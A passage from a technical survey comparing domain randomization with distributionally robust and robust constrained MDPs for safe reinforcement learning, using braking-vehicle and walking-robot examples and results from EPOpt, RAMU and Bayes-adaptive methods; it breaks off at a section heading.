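The Wasserstein-1 distance allows for changes in the vehicles themselves. It is the smallest average distance that the values of ξ must move to turn μ into ν. A ball of radius 0.1 m/s² around μ contains the fleet in which every vehicle brakes 0.1 m/s² less hard than under μ, and also fleets in which a tenth of the vehicles lose 1 m/s² of braking and the rest stay the same.

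An adversary who wants to break the budget would use the second option. The cheapest vehicles to move below a threshold x are the weakest ones. If x is below 4, moving a share m of the fleet down to x uses up

$$m\,(4-x) + 2m^2$$

of the radius. The budget allows a tenth of the fleet to overshoot, so m = 0.1. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can reach x = 3.2 by taking the tenth between 4 and 4.4, whose mean is 4.2, and lowering it by 1 on average. The policy must then stop every vehicle down to 3.2, and its speed is √64 = 8.0 m/s.

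| Ambiguity set around μ | Speed | Weakest vehicle that stops |
|---|---|---|
| μ alone (averaged constraint) | 9.38 m/s | 4.40 m/s² |
| Density at most 5 times that of μ (CVaR, α = 0.2) | 9.03 m/s | 4.08 m/s² |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 9.02 m/s | 4.07 m/s² |
| Every distribution on 4 to 8 (worst-case constraint) | 8.94 m/s | 4.00 m/s² |
| Wasserstein-1 ball, radius 0.1 m/s² | 8.00 m/s | 3.20 m/s² |

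At 8.0 m/s, a vehicle with ξ = 3.5 stops after 9.14 metres even though it is outside the range. However, the Wasserstein constraint doesn't cover a fleet made up only of such vehicles, because turning μ into that fleet means moving every vehicle, by 2.5 m/s² on average, which is 25 times the radius. The ball does contain a fleet in which 13% of the vehicles have ξ = 3.5. Since costs are never negative, each of these vehicles can cost at most about 0.76, which is the budget of 0.1 divided by their share of the fleet. In the braking example, a cost below 1 has to be 0, so these vehicles must cost 0. With graded costs, a policy could satisfy the Wasserstein constraint while each of them costs more than seven times the budget.

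Expanding the ball until it includes a distribution containing only that vehicle does not solve the problem. Above a radius of 0.42, the adversary can give a tenth of the fleet zero deceleration, and those vehicles overshoot at any speed. At a radius of 2.5, the only policy that meets the constraint is to stand still.

The radius also depends on how the designer measures distance between simulators. The unit is obvious when only a single deceleration varies, but when masses, friction coefficients and delays vary together, the designer has to decide how many kilograms count as much as a millisecond, and that choice changes which fleets are in the ball. A ball over ξ contains only fleets that the simulator can express, however large its radius, so none of them includes the vehicle with the half-second brake lag. To cover that vehicle, the ball must be defined by a distance between next-state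 distributions instead of one between parameters.

### Training on the worst simulators

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) was an early use of CVaR in deep reinforcement learning. It maximizes the average return over the worst fraction ε of simulators instead of over all of them. Each iteration draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction ε of runs with the lowest returns. With ε = 0.1, it discards 216 of the 240 runs.

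Discarding the good runs from the beginning made learning unstable, possibly because a policy that sees only its failures has trouble discovering what success looks like. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all runs for the first 100 iterations and on the worst ones for the next 100. They tested the policies on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after randomizing its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. These are the returns over a grid of simulators:

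| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All randomized runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst fifth (ε = 0.2) | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

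Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. The gains did not grow steadily as ε decreased. Training on the worst half produced a lower 10th percentile than plain randomization, and the 5th percentile barely changed between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. These returns measure hopping speed and staying upright, and the experiment had no separate safety budget.

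EPOpt's objective concerns the worst simulators, ranked by expected return, but its algorithm ranks single runs, so it also selects unlucky runs in good simulators. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and a policy falls in 10% of its runs in every simulator. The worst tenth of simulators then has an expected cost of 0.1, like all the others, but the worst tenth of runs consists entirely of falls and has an expected cost of 1. Ranking runs is therefore more conservative and makes a safety budget harder to meet.

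This extra caution gives robustness to changes in the transition probabilities. Chow and colleagues proved that, for a process with finitely many states, the CVaR of total cost over runs equals the largest expected cost an adversary can cause by changing those probabilities at every step. The adversary multiplies each probability by a factor, and the product of these factors along any run can be at most 1/α. In domain randomization, the draw of the simulator can be treated as the first transition. With α = 0.1, the adversary can use the whole factor of 10 to make bad simulators more common, or keep some of it to make bad luck more likely later in the run.

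EPOpt also updates its distribution over simulators with data from the target system, which moves the centre of the ambiguity set instead of enlarging it. In a test where the target was another simulation, far from the initial distribution, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target. Rajeswaran and colleagues say a method that learns without a simulator needs more than 20,000.

Vinitsky and colleagues, who call EPOpt's objective a soft version of the worst case, later trained a population of adversaries that push on the robot through its own motors, with one drawn at random for each run. They used several because a single adversary can make a policy brittle. For example, a robot that always meets wind from the north learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. On Hopper, in tests with altered friction, three adversaries raised the average return from 472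 to 1,598, compared with 913 for one adversary. Ordinary domain randomization did slightly better, at 1,636. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) apply a risk measure at every transition and prove that this too is a form of DRO.

### Is the robustness implicit?

Many descriptions of domain randomization don't clearly distinguish a distribution from an ambiguity set. Muratore and colleagues write that, in domain randomization, the ambiguity set "closely relates" to the distribution over simulator parameters, and they give a KL ball around a nominal distribution as an example of such a set. The distribution μ can be the centre of such a ball, but the centre alone doesn't give the guarantee that comes from the ball. Muratore and colleagues also call the policies robust, meaning that the policies work for a whole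 set of environments instead of overfitting to one. This is a weaker claim than meeting a constraint for every distribution in a set.

In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the distribution specifies the variations the engineers want the policy to be robust to. A wider distribution covers larger discrepancies but may make the policy more conservative. Widening an ambiguity set has a similar effect, because adding distributions never lowers the supremum, so the constraint becomes stricter or stays the same. However, widening μ can loosen the averaged constraint, as it did when the braking range grew to include stronger brakes.

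Domain randomization is arguably still distributionally robust implicitly, since policies trained this way often work on machines that nobody simulated. Some of this robustness could come from the averaged objective, and some from training a single policy to work across many simulators.

The averaged objective adds little robustness, since the fleet bound kd grows with k and doesn't apply outside the range. Queeney and Benosman describe averaging as a risk-neutral attitude toward uncertainty about the dynamics. Averaging gives more robustness when the cost can become infinite. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) studies systems with linear dynamics, where the controller is a matrix of gains and the cost is quadratic in the state and the control effort. The cost is infinite for any system the gains fail to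 stabilize. A controller that destabilizes even a thousandth of the simulators therefore has an infinite average cost, so minimizing the average also ensures stability for practically every simulator in the range. The paper's convergence proof requires a narrow range and a starting controller that already stabilizes all of it. A safety cost of 1 for a fall has no such effect, because a few falls raise the average only slightly.

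Sharing one policy among many simulators contributes more. If an engineer trains only on the average vehicle, with ξ = 6, the fastest speed at which it stops is 10.95 m/s, and half of the 4–8 fleet overshoots. Randomization with the averaged constraint reduces this to a tenth of the fleet because the policy must choose one speed without knowing which vehicle it is driving. The CVaR constraint at α = 0.2 reduces it to 2%. The Hopper results show a similar split. Going from one simulator to many raised the 10th percentile from 414 to 1,354 with the objective unchanged, and training on the worst tenth raised it to 2,848. At the 5th percentile, randomization alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

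A shared policy can also help with systems outside every ambiguity set over ξ. The vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second lag needs 16.3 metres to stop from 12.65 m/s, the limit for a vehicle with ξ = 8 and no lag. From 9.38 m/s it needs 10.2 metres and overshoots by 19 centimetres, and from 9.03 m/s it stops after 9.6 metres. The policy drives more slowly because it was trained to accommodate vehicles with weak brakes, and the margin this gave vehicles with strong brakes happened to be large enough to absorb the lag. A vehicle with the same lag and ξ = 4.2 would need more than 14 metres to stop from 9.03 m/s.

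Experiments show the same effect. Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed Hopper's torso mass at 6 in training and randomized the other three parameters. The policy still worked for a broad range of masses, although less well than when they randomized the mass too. A plausible reason is that changes in friction, damping and inertia disturb a hop in some of the same ways as a change in mass. Vinitsky and colleagues scaled friction by one factor for the whole body in training, then tested with high friction on some body parts and low friction on others. Besides the gain on Hopper, randomization raised the average return in these tests from 2,908 to 3,613 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. On Half-Cheetah it lowered the return by 35%, much as it had within the training range.

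The expectation behind this practice is that the policy will treat the final system as "just another variation of parameters" (*Active Domain Randomization*, 2019). No theorem about ambiguity sets supports that expectation when the system is outside the range, and the Half-Cheetah result shows that it can fail. The expectation is also weaker when the policy has memory. A vehicle that measures its own deceleration and drives at √(20ξ) uses all 10 metres to stop, so it has no margin. If its brakes respond half a second late and it doesn't detect the delay, it overshoots by 4.5 to 6.3 metres, whatever its deceleration.

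## How does it differ from solving a robust constrained MDP?

The ambiguity sets in the previous section contain fleets, so their guarantees hold for a fleet as a whole. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) uses a set of dynamics instead, and its solution has to work on each member of the set separately, which suits a customer who owns only one machine.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

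Robust MDPs took their modern form around 2005, in papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. The designer writes down an uncertainty set 𝒫. Each member P gives a next-state distribution for every state and action, so it describes completely how one machine might behave. The robust constrained MDP adds a budget:

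$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} C(\pi,P) \le d.$$

The randomization distribution μ does not appear in this problem. If 𝒫 contains one member for each ξ in the randomization range, the constraint is the worst-case constraint from the braking example, where every vehicle has to stop. Most of the theory uses a larger set because the standard solution method requires one.

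That standard way is dynamic programming. It computes a value V(s) for each state, meaning the best total reward obtainable from there, out of the values of the states that can follow. The robust version credits each action only with what it earns under the worst next-state distribution:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

Here 𝒫ₛ,ₐ is the set of next-state distributions that 𝒫 allows after action a in state s. We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right side. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. The worst-case cost of a fixed policy satisfies a similar equation, with a maximum over 𝒫ₛ,ₐ in place of the minimum.

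The equation takes a separate minimum at every state and action, which is valid only if each next-state distribution can vary without restricting the others. This property is called (s, a)-rectangularity. A family of simulators with one friction coefficient lacks it, because choosing the friction at one state fixes it at all of them.

### One friction value per episode, or a new one at every step

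An adversary could pick the dynamics in two ways. It could choose ξ at the start of an episode and have to keep it, which matches the usual form of domain randomization, or it could choose new dynamics at every state and action.

Suppose a walking robot starts upright on a floor whose friction is either low or high. While upright, the robot slides if friction is low and keeps walking if friction is high. Once sliding, it comes to rest if friction is low, but if friction is high, its feet catch and it tips over. Tipping over has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting.

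If the friction stays fixed at either value, the robot never tips. It slides to a stop on the slippery floor and doesn't slide at all on the grippy one. The averaged cost is therefore 0 for every μ, and the worst-case cost over ξ is also 0. But the step-by-step adversary picks low friction while the robot is upright and high friction once it slides, so the robot always tips and the cost is 1. The Bellman equation also gives 1, because it finds the worst friction at each state separately.

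Grand-Clément proves that, for a memoryless policy, the step-by-step adversary is equivalent to the smallest rectangular set that contains the simulators. For this robot the set has four members, because it combines low or high friction at the start with low or high friction after a slide. Two are the original simulators, and the robot tips over in one of the new ones.

That combination cannot occur on a uniform floor, so the step-by-step adversary is too pessimistic there. It can occur where wet tiles lead onto a carpet. No single friction value reproduces such a floor, so it is an unmodelled effect for this simulator and lies outside every ambiguity set over ξ, but the rectangular set contains it. Enlarging a set of simulators to make it rectangular therefore adds some real hazards along with the impossible ones.

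Sometimes the enlargement adds no pessimism. If the braking vehicle's stop is divided into short steps and the adversary can choose any deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s² at each step, it always chooses 4, because weak brakes are worst at every speed. The speed limit remains 8.94 m/s, and the guarantee now also covers vehicles whose brakes fade from 8 to 4 m/s² as they heat up. The enlargement adds pessimism when the worst parameter value differs between states, as it does for the walking robot.

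### What memory is worth against each adversary

In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent keeps returning to a fork where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the largest possible total discounted reward is 4.74.

If the correct action never changes, an agent with memory can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. This guarantees an expected total of 4.29. Without memory, the best strategy is to choose at random every time, which guarantees 2.37. If the adversary can swap the two actions before each visit, past observations are useless, and the best guaranteed total is 2.37 even with memory. If the adversary can swap them after seeing the agent's choice, the guaranteed total is 0.

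These numbers illustrate a general theorem. In a rectangular robust MDP, the adversary can choose separately at every state, or at every state and action, and some memoryless policy is always optimal. Solving one therefore gives up the benefit that memory gave Peng and colleagues' real robot arm.

But a policy that relies on memory can fail if the brakes change after it has measured them. Suppose a vehicle measures a deceleration of 8 m/s² early in its approach and drives at 12.65 m/s, the fastest speed at which it can still stop within the 10 metres available. If its brakes weaken to 4 m/s² once it has slowed to 5 m/s, it needs 11.6 metres to stop. A memoryless policy that allows for the worst deceleration at every step would have stopped it in time.

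Keeping the one-ξ-per-episode adversary avoids the pessimism but makes the problem much harder to solve. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. For a finite list of simulators this computation is easy, since one can evaluate the policy in each. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard even then. With γ = 0.9 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost is at most 10, and their result holds for every error margin below about 3.6.

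They also show that training can fail with just two simulators and three states. In their example, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises that cost, although a quite different policy has a cost of only 0.1. Gradient-based training that starts at the first policy stays near it.

### Why a safety budget makes the problem harder

The usual penalty method, which maximizes reward minus λ times cost, turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP for each value of λ. This reduction still works when the constraint is averaged over simulators, because reward and cost come from the same simulators with the same weights. It doesn't work for a worst-case constraint, because the dynamics that are worst for reward are often not worst for cost.

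Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for distance and incurs a cost for collisions. On a grippy floor it earns 6 and never collides. On a slippery floor it glides further and earns 10, but its collision cost is 2. With λ = 1, its penalized score is 6 on the grippy floor and 8 on the slippery one, so its worst score on either floor is 6. The robust constrained problem combines the worst reward, 6, with the worst cost, 2, to get 4. Neither floor produces that score, so no single Bellman equation computes it.

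Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show how this can leave training stuck at a suboptimal policy. In their example with two simulators, the reward objective is worst in one and the constraint is worst in the other. An action that improves the objective in the first simulator worsens the constraint in the second, and at one policy the two gradients cancel. A slight change to the example makes that policy a local minimum, where every small change raises the penalized cost. They prove that for any γ there are problems in which such a local minimum is worse than the best policy by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.9 that is 1.69, in units where the total cost of one kind is at most 10.

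The penalty method also depends on strong duality, the property that, for the right λ, the best penalized score equals the best reward achievable within the budget. Ordinary CMDPs have this property under mild conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents one of several methods that try to avoid relying on it in the robust case.

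Whether strong duality fails depends on which policies the designer allows. Suppose the designer can pick one of several policies at random at the start of each episode, and the adversary has to choose the dynamics before the policy is picked. The mixture's worst-case reward is then at least the average of the policies' worst-case rewards, and its worst-case cost is at most the average of their worst-case costs. By standard convex analysis, strong duality follows as long as some policy stays strictly within the budget. However, a mixture can satisfy the budget and still be very dangerous on rare occasions, like the vehicle that drove at 20 m/s in one run out of ten.

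The problem is harder with several budgets. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that, with several worst-case constraints, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any memoryless policy satisfies them all, including when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Their proof needs many different cost functions. With a single budget, such as a limit on collisions, and a rectangular set, a designer can check whether any policy satisfies it by finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. That is a rectangular robust MDP, which can be solved with the Bellman equation. Finding the most rewarding policy that satisfies the budget is still difficult.

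### What the algorithms prove

Russel et al. and Mankowitz et al. proposed the first practical methods in 2020. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He et al., 2024), both estimate the policy's worst-case performance over the uncertainty set and then improve the policy with a standard algorithm. That algorithm treats the worst-case dynamics as fixed, but they change whenever the policy does, so an update can make worst-case performance worse. Neither method has a convergence guarantee. In 2022, Wang et al. proposed a method that uses the correct robust gradient and adjusts λ during training. Sun et al. say that it covers only problems with finitely many states and can violate the constraint during training.

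Sun and colleagues update the policy in two steps. They first search near the current policy for one with a higher worst-case reward, then project the result onto the policies that satisfy the constraint for every member of the uncertainty set. The search stays near the current policy so that its worst dynamics remain a good approximation for the new one. They prove bounds on the change in worst-case reward and on the constraint violation at each update, and their method works with continuous states. But the bounds rely on finding the worst dynamics. A gradient search can do this accurately in small problems. In large ones, the algorithm searches only a restricted family of dynamics, formed by multiplying each nominal next-state probability by an exponential factor, much as the worst fleet in a KL ball reweights simulators. If the true worst case lies outside that family, the algorithm underestimates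 the cost.

In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) replace the constraints with a penalty and claim the first efficient and provable solution for one class of uncertainty sets. They also find that a popular class of iterative methods can handle robustness or constraints separately but is intractable when both are present. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) judged that no existing work, including Zhang and colleagues', satisfactorily proves that the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

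The paper's alternative, the epigraph form, avoids adding the two gradients. The trainer sets a target for the objective and treats it as one more constraint. A gradient method then reduces the largest constraint violation. If it can remove all violations, the target is achievable and the trainer makes it stricter; otherwise, the trainer relaxes it. The paper originally claimed that this search finds a policy within ε of optimal, using a number of evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴.

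That claim is wrong, as an erratum on the paper's first page now states. The proof replaced a minimum over a set with a minimum over all weighted averages of its members. Suppose y must be −1 or 1, and an opponent then chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximize xy. The opponent can always reach 1, but if y could also be 0, the average of −1 and 1, the opponent would get 0. The proof made the same kind of substitution with the gradients at several worst cases, and the three-state example above shows that the conclusion is also false.

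The epigraph form still has the same solution as the original problem, and the search is still valid if another method can carry out the inner step. Experiments also support the algorithm as a heuristic. On small random problems with five constraints, it found policies that met the constraints in all three settings, while penalty methods failed in some of them.

The 2026 paper also proves that gradient methods succeed under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that every policy has a single worst set of dynamics, and another is satisfied by rectangular robust MDPs with one cost function. Even then, the bound on the number of updates contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ for γ = 0.99. The bound shows that training converges, but it is too large to be a useful estimate of how long training takes.

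Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the total cost of a run with its highest single cost. If the cost is the number of metres a vehicle has gone past the line, this constraint limits the farthest overshoot. They show that strong duality can fail here even without model uncertainty, in a problem with only two states, so they drop λ and minimize the larger of two numbers:

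$$\min_{\pi}\ \max\Big\{ \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,L(\pi),\ K(\pi) - b \Big\}.$$

L is the worst-case total loss of reward, which lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), K is the worst-case peak cost, b is its limit, and β is a large constant. For the best policy that respects the limit, K − b is at most 0 and L/β is at most 1/(β(1 − γ)), so the larger of the two is at most ε if β is at least 1/(ε(1 − γ)). The policy that minimizes the larger of L/β and K − b does at least as well, so its worst-case peak cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, and it loses no more reward than the best safe policy.

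With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β has to be 1,000, so the reward influences training only once the violation is nearly gone. The proof applies to exact minimizers, but the experiments train neural networks with approximate updates. The recursion that defines K also gives the true peak cost only when the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise it partly averages over outcomes, so if a vehicle ends up 40 metres past the line in one run out of ten and stops in time in the rest, the recursion can give about 4 metres.

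### Risk measures on perturbed transitions

All of these methods have to search for the worst dynamics or derive a formula for them. Queeney and Benosman avoid the search with RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), which collects data from one training environment, possibly a real machine, and generates variations in the dynamics afterwards.

Suppose the data contain a step in which a joint moved from 0 to 10 cm. RAMU draws five random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies the movement by each, giving five possible next positions between 8 and 12 cm. A learned network then estimates the future cost from each position. RAMU sorts the five estimates from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average, which becomes the training target for the network. With the risk measure used in the RAMU experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five estimates are 0.5, 0.3,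 0.2, 0.1 and 0, their plain average is 0.22 and the weighted one is 0.34. RAMU handles reward the same way, except that the lowest estimate gets the largest weight.

Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem. In that problem, an adversary can reweight the possible dynamics independently at each state and action, so the problem is rectangular. The adversary can shift only a limited amount of probability among them, which makes RAMU less pessimistic than a full worst case.

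In the walking robot example, friction could be low or high with equal probability at every step, independently of the past. The robot then slides in half of the runs and tips in a quarter, which gives an expected cost of 0.25. The same risk measure raises each probability of one half to 0.77, so its estimate of the cost is 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6. This is higher than the expected cost but lower than the cost of 1 under the step-by-step adversary. Domain randomization with one friction value per episode gives a cost of 0.

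The scaling rule limits the perturbations RAMU can generate. A coordinate that did not change in the recorded step does not change in any perturbed version, so if the robot never slips sideways in the data, the perturbations don't include sideways slips. The theorem assumes exact risk measures, but the algorithm estimates them using five samples and a neural network.

### Comparing the approaches

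| | Averaged constraint | Robust constrained MDP with a rectangular set | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer specifies | A simulator and a distribution μ over its parameters | A set of next-state distributions for each state and action | One training environment, the size of the perturbations and a risk measure |
| Guarantee if the constraint holds | Mean cost over μ is within budget | Cost is within budget for every system in the set | Mean cost is within budget for every allowed reweighting of the perturbations |
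| Extra computation | None beyond running the simulators | A worst-case search at every state and action, or an approximation | A few extra network evaluations and a sort for each recorded step |
| Cost it assigns to the walking robot | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Use of many simulators in parallel | Direct | Awkward | Unnecessary |

The robust constrained MDP gives the strongest guarantee because its constraint must hold for every system in the uncertainty set, however rare. This makes the policy more cautious, and the effect grows with the length of the task. Suppose the nominal robot never falls, but the uncertainty set allows a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the worst-case chance of a fall is 63%. To keep it within a 10% budget, the designer has to cut the allowance to about 0.01% per step. Few engineers know their robot's dynamics that precisely, so if the set is wide enough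 to plausibly include the real robot, there may be no policy that meets the budget.

Domain randomization avoids this build-up because each simulator stays consistent for a whole run. A worst-case constraint over fixed simulators avoids it too, and can also use parallel simulation, but it is sensitive to noise. Suppose a policy falls in exactly 10% of runs in each of 100 simulators, and a trainer runs it ten times in each. The pooled estimate from all 1,000 runs is accurate to about one percentage point. But there is a 72% chance that at least one simulator shows four or more falls in its ten runs. The trainer would then estimate a worst-case fall rate of at least 40% and make the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

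RAMU is the least resource-intensive way to get some protection against dynamics that change within a run, and in Queeney and Benosman's tests its policies met their safety budgets slightly more often than those from domain randomization. It does not guarantee anything about a particular machine, so a system whose dynamics are always at the worst end of the perturbations has no special protection, just as a single bad vehicle had none under the CVaR constraint.

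No method in the table guarantees anything outside the set the designer chose. In an exercise, Grand-Clément notes that if a designer builds the uncertainty set from data so that it contains the real dynamics with 95% probability, the worst-case guarantee holds for the real system with at least 95% probability. The exercise assumes that the real transition probabilities stay fixed, and the hard part is building such a set.

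A rectangular set that allows any deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s² at each step includes brakes that fade or grip unevenly, but not the vehicle whose brakes do nothing for half a second. RAMU trained on a vehicle with a deceleration of 8 m/s² also misses this lag, because it scales each recorded change in speed by 0.8 to 1.2, so its perturbed vehicles always slow down at between 6.4 and 9.6 m/s². Widening either set to include zero deceleration at every step would also admit a vehicle that never brakes. To include only the lag, the designer has to know that it exists or measure how far the real next states lie from the simulated ones. As and colleagues base SPiDR on that distance.

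## Is the randomization distribution a Bayesian prior?

A robust MDP specifies which dynamics are possible but not how likely each one is, whereas domain randomization assigns them probabilities through the randomization distribution μ. So far μ has described a fleet of machines, but it can also describe an engineer's uncertainty about a single machine. Bayesian statisticians call such a distribution a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing any data. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) call μ a prior over simulator parameters and the ideal trained policy its Bayes policy.

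On this reading, the averaged constraint gives a statement about a single vehicle. An engineer who believes μ should assign a 10% probability to the vehicle always overshooting at 9.38 m/s. That probability reflects the engineer's uncertainty about the vehicle, so it is only as good as μ.

Engineers rarely choose μ to represent what they believe about the real system. Peng and colleagues let the arm's link masses rise to four times their defaults, though they can hardly have thought their real arm might be that heavy. They wanted a policy that could cope with variety. But whatever the reason for choosing μ, training produces the policy that is best for someone whose prior is μ.

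### Inferring the simulator from the history

That policy depends on what it can learn during a run. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study the underlying problem. A latent MDP consists of M MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays in force until the end, and the agent isn't told which. The agent can keep a belief b(m), the probability that it is in simulator m given everything it has observed. If the rewards are the same in every simulator, the belief changes after each step according to Bayes' rule:

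$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\,p_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,p_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

In the walking robot example, low and high friction are equally likely, so the robot's belief starts at one half for each. An upright robot slides only if friction is low, so after a slide it assigns probability one to low friction. The robot tips over only if friction is high, so it now has no chance of tipping.

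The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns this into an ordinary planning problem by making the history part of the state. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) defines the transition probabilities of the Bayes-adaptive MDP as the average over all possible dynamics, weighted by the current belief. Because the weights change with the evidence, averaging this way is equivalent to drawing one simulator and keeping it.

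If a designer instead averages the dynamics with the original weights at every step, the friction changes at random as the robot walks, and the robot tips in a quarter of its runs, as before. Mixing the dynamics can also hide danger. If the braking simulator redraws ξ at each of many short time steps, every vehicle's average deceleration is close to 6 m/s², and almost all stop in time from just under 10.95 m/s. A real vehicle keeps its own brakes, so a little under half of the 4–8 m/s² fleet would overshoot at that speed.

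A betting game from Rigter and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. A player starts with 10 units and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown but fixed for the whole game, and averages 10/11 under the prior. If the chance were redrawn in each round, the player would lose all six rounds once in 1.8 million games. With a fixed chance, this happens about once in 54 games, because the prior includes some games that the player almost never wins. Rigter and colleagues planned a policy on the averaged dynamics to maximize the mean result of the worst 3% of games. In 2,000 test games, the worst 3% ended with no money. When their planner had the same goal but tracked its belief about the chance of winning, the worst 3% ended with 9.98 on average, because the player hardly bet.

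### Policies with memory in practice

Robot policies don't usually apply Bayes' rule explicitly. As Chen and colleagues describe, engineers often use recurrent neural networks, which carry a numerical summary of the past from one step to the next. Training on many simulators rewards the network for storing information that helps it tell them apart.

Kwon and colleagues note that, with M simulators, the best policy without memory earns at least 1/M of the reward that the best policy with memory earns. This is because a memoryless policy can always follow the best policy for the simulator with the highest possible reward. It then earns the full amount in one simulator out of M, and rewards are never negative, so it earns at least 1/M of the maximum on average. With 100 simulators, this guarantees only 1%. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent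 Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove that some loss is unavoidable. If action A is better by δ in one simulator and action B is better by δ in another, a memoryless policy that picks A with probability q loses (1 − q)δ in the first and qδ in the second, so it loses at least δ/2 in one of them, however much data it trains on.

Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy with memory is PSPACE-hard, even when every simulator is fully known. (PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.) Kwon and colleagues also prove that an agent that has to learn the simulators by acting in them may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with M. This matters less for domain randomization, since the trainer built the simulators and can look up ξ. PSPACE-hardness still applies, so a trained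 network only approximates the Bayes policy, and we don't know how well.

### What Chen and colleagues prove

Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that training finds the optimal policy with memory for a uniform μ. They then ask how well it does on the real system. An episode has H steps, and the gap is the reward it gives up there:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\xi^*) - J(\pi,\xi^*),$$

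where ξ* stands for the real system and J is the undiscounted total reward. The comparison is with a policy designed for the real system by someone who knows its dynamics exactly. The worst possible gap is H.

Besides assuming that the real system is one of the simulators, they assume that every simulator has a diameter of at most D. This means that from any state, some policy reaches any other state within D steps on average. They then bound the gap in three cases, up to constant factors:

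| Simulators | Extra condition | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| M | Any two differ by at least δ in their next-state distributions at some state and action | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M | None | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | Simulators close to the real one give similar rewards | D √(d_e H log(H𝒩)) / w + Lε |

In the first row, S is the number of states. The gap grows only with a power of log H, so over a long run the policy loses almost nothing per step. Fickinger and colleagues report a tighter derivation in which the gap grows with log H itself. In the second row, the simulators may be nearly identical, and the gap grows with the square root of H, apart from a logarithmic factor.

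In the third row, d_e and 𝒩 measure how complex the family of simulators is, and L is the rate at which the policy's reward changes between neighbouring simulators. The important quantity is w, the probability under μ of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real one. If six independent parameters must each fall in a given tenth of their range, w is one in a million, and dividing by it makes the main term of the bound a million times larger.

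Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy with memory, there is a set of M simulators and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least proportional to √(DMH). So no training method can, in general, make the gap grow more slowly than the square root of H, though better proofs might tighten the dependence on M.

The guarantees are informative only for very long runs. With 100 simulators, a diameter of 10 and a constant factor of 1, the second bound stays above the trivial value H until H reaches about 2.6 billion steps. At 50 steps per second, that is 20 months of continuous operation. The theorem explains how randomization and memory can be enough in principle, but it gives no useful bound for a robot that runs for ten minutes.

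### A policy that identifies the system first

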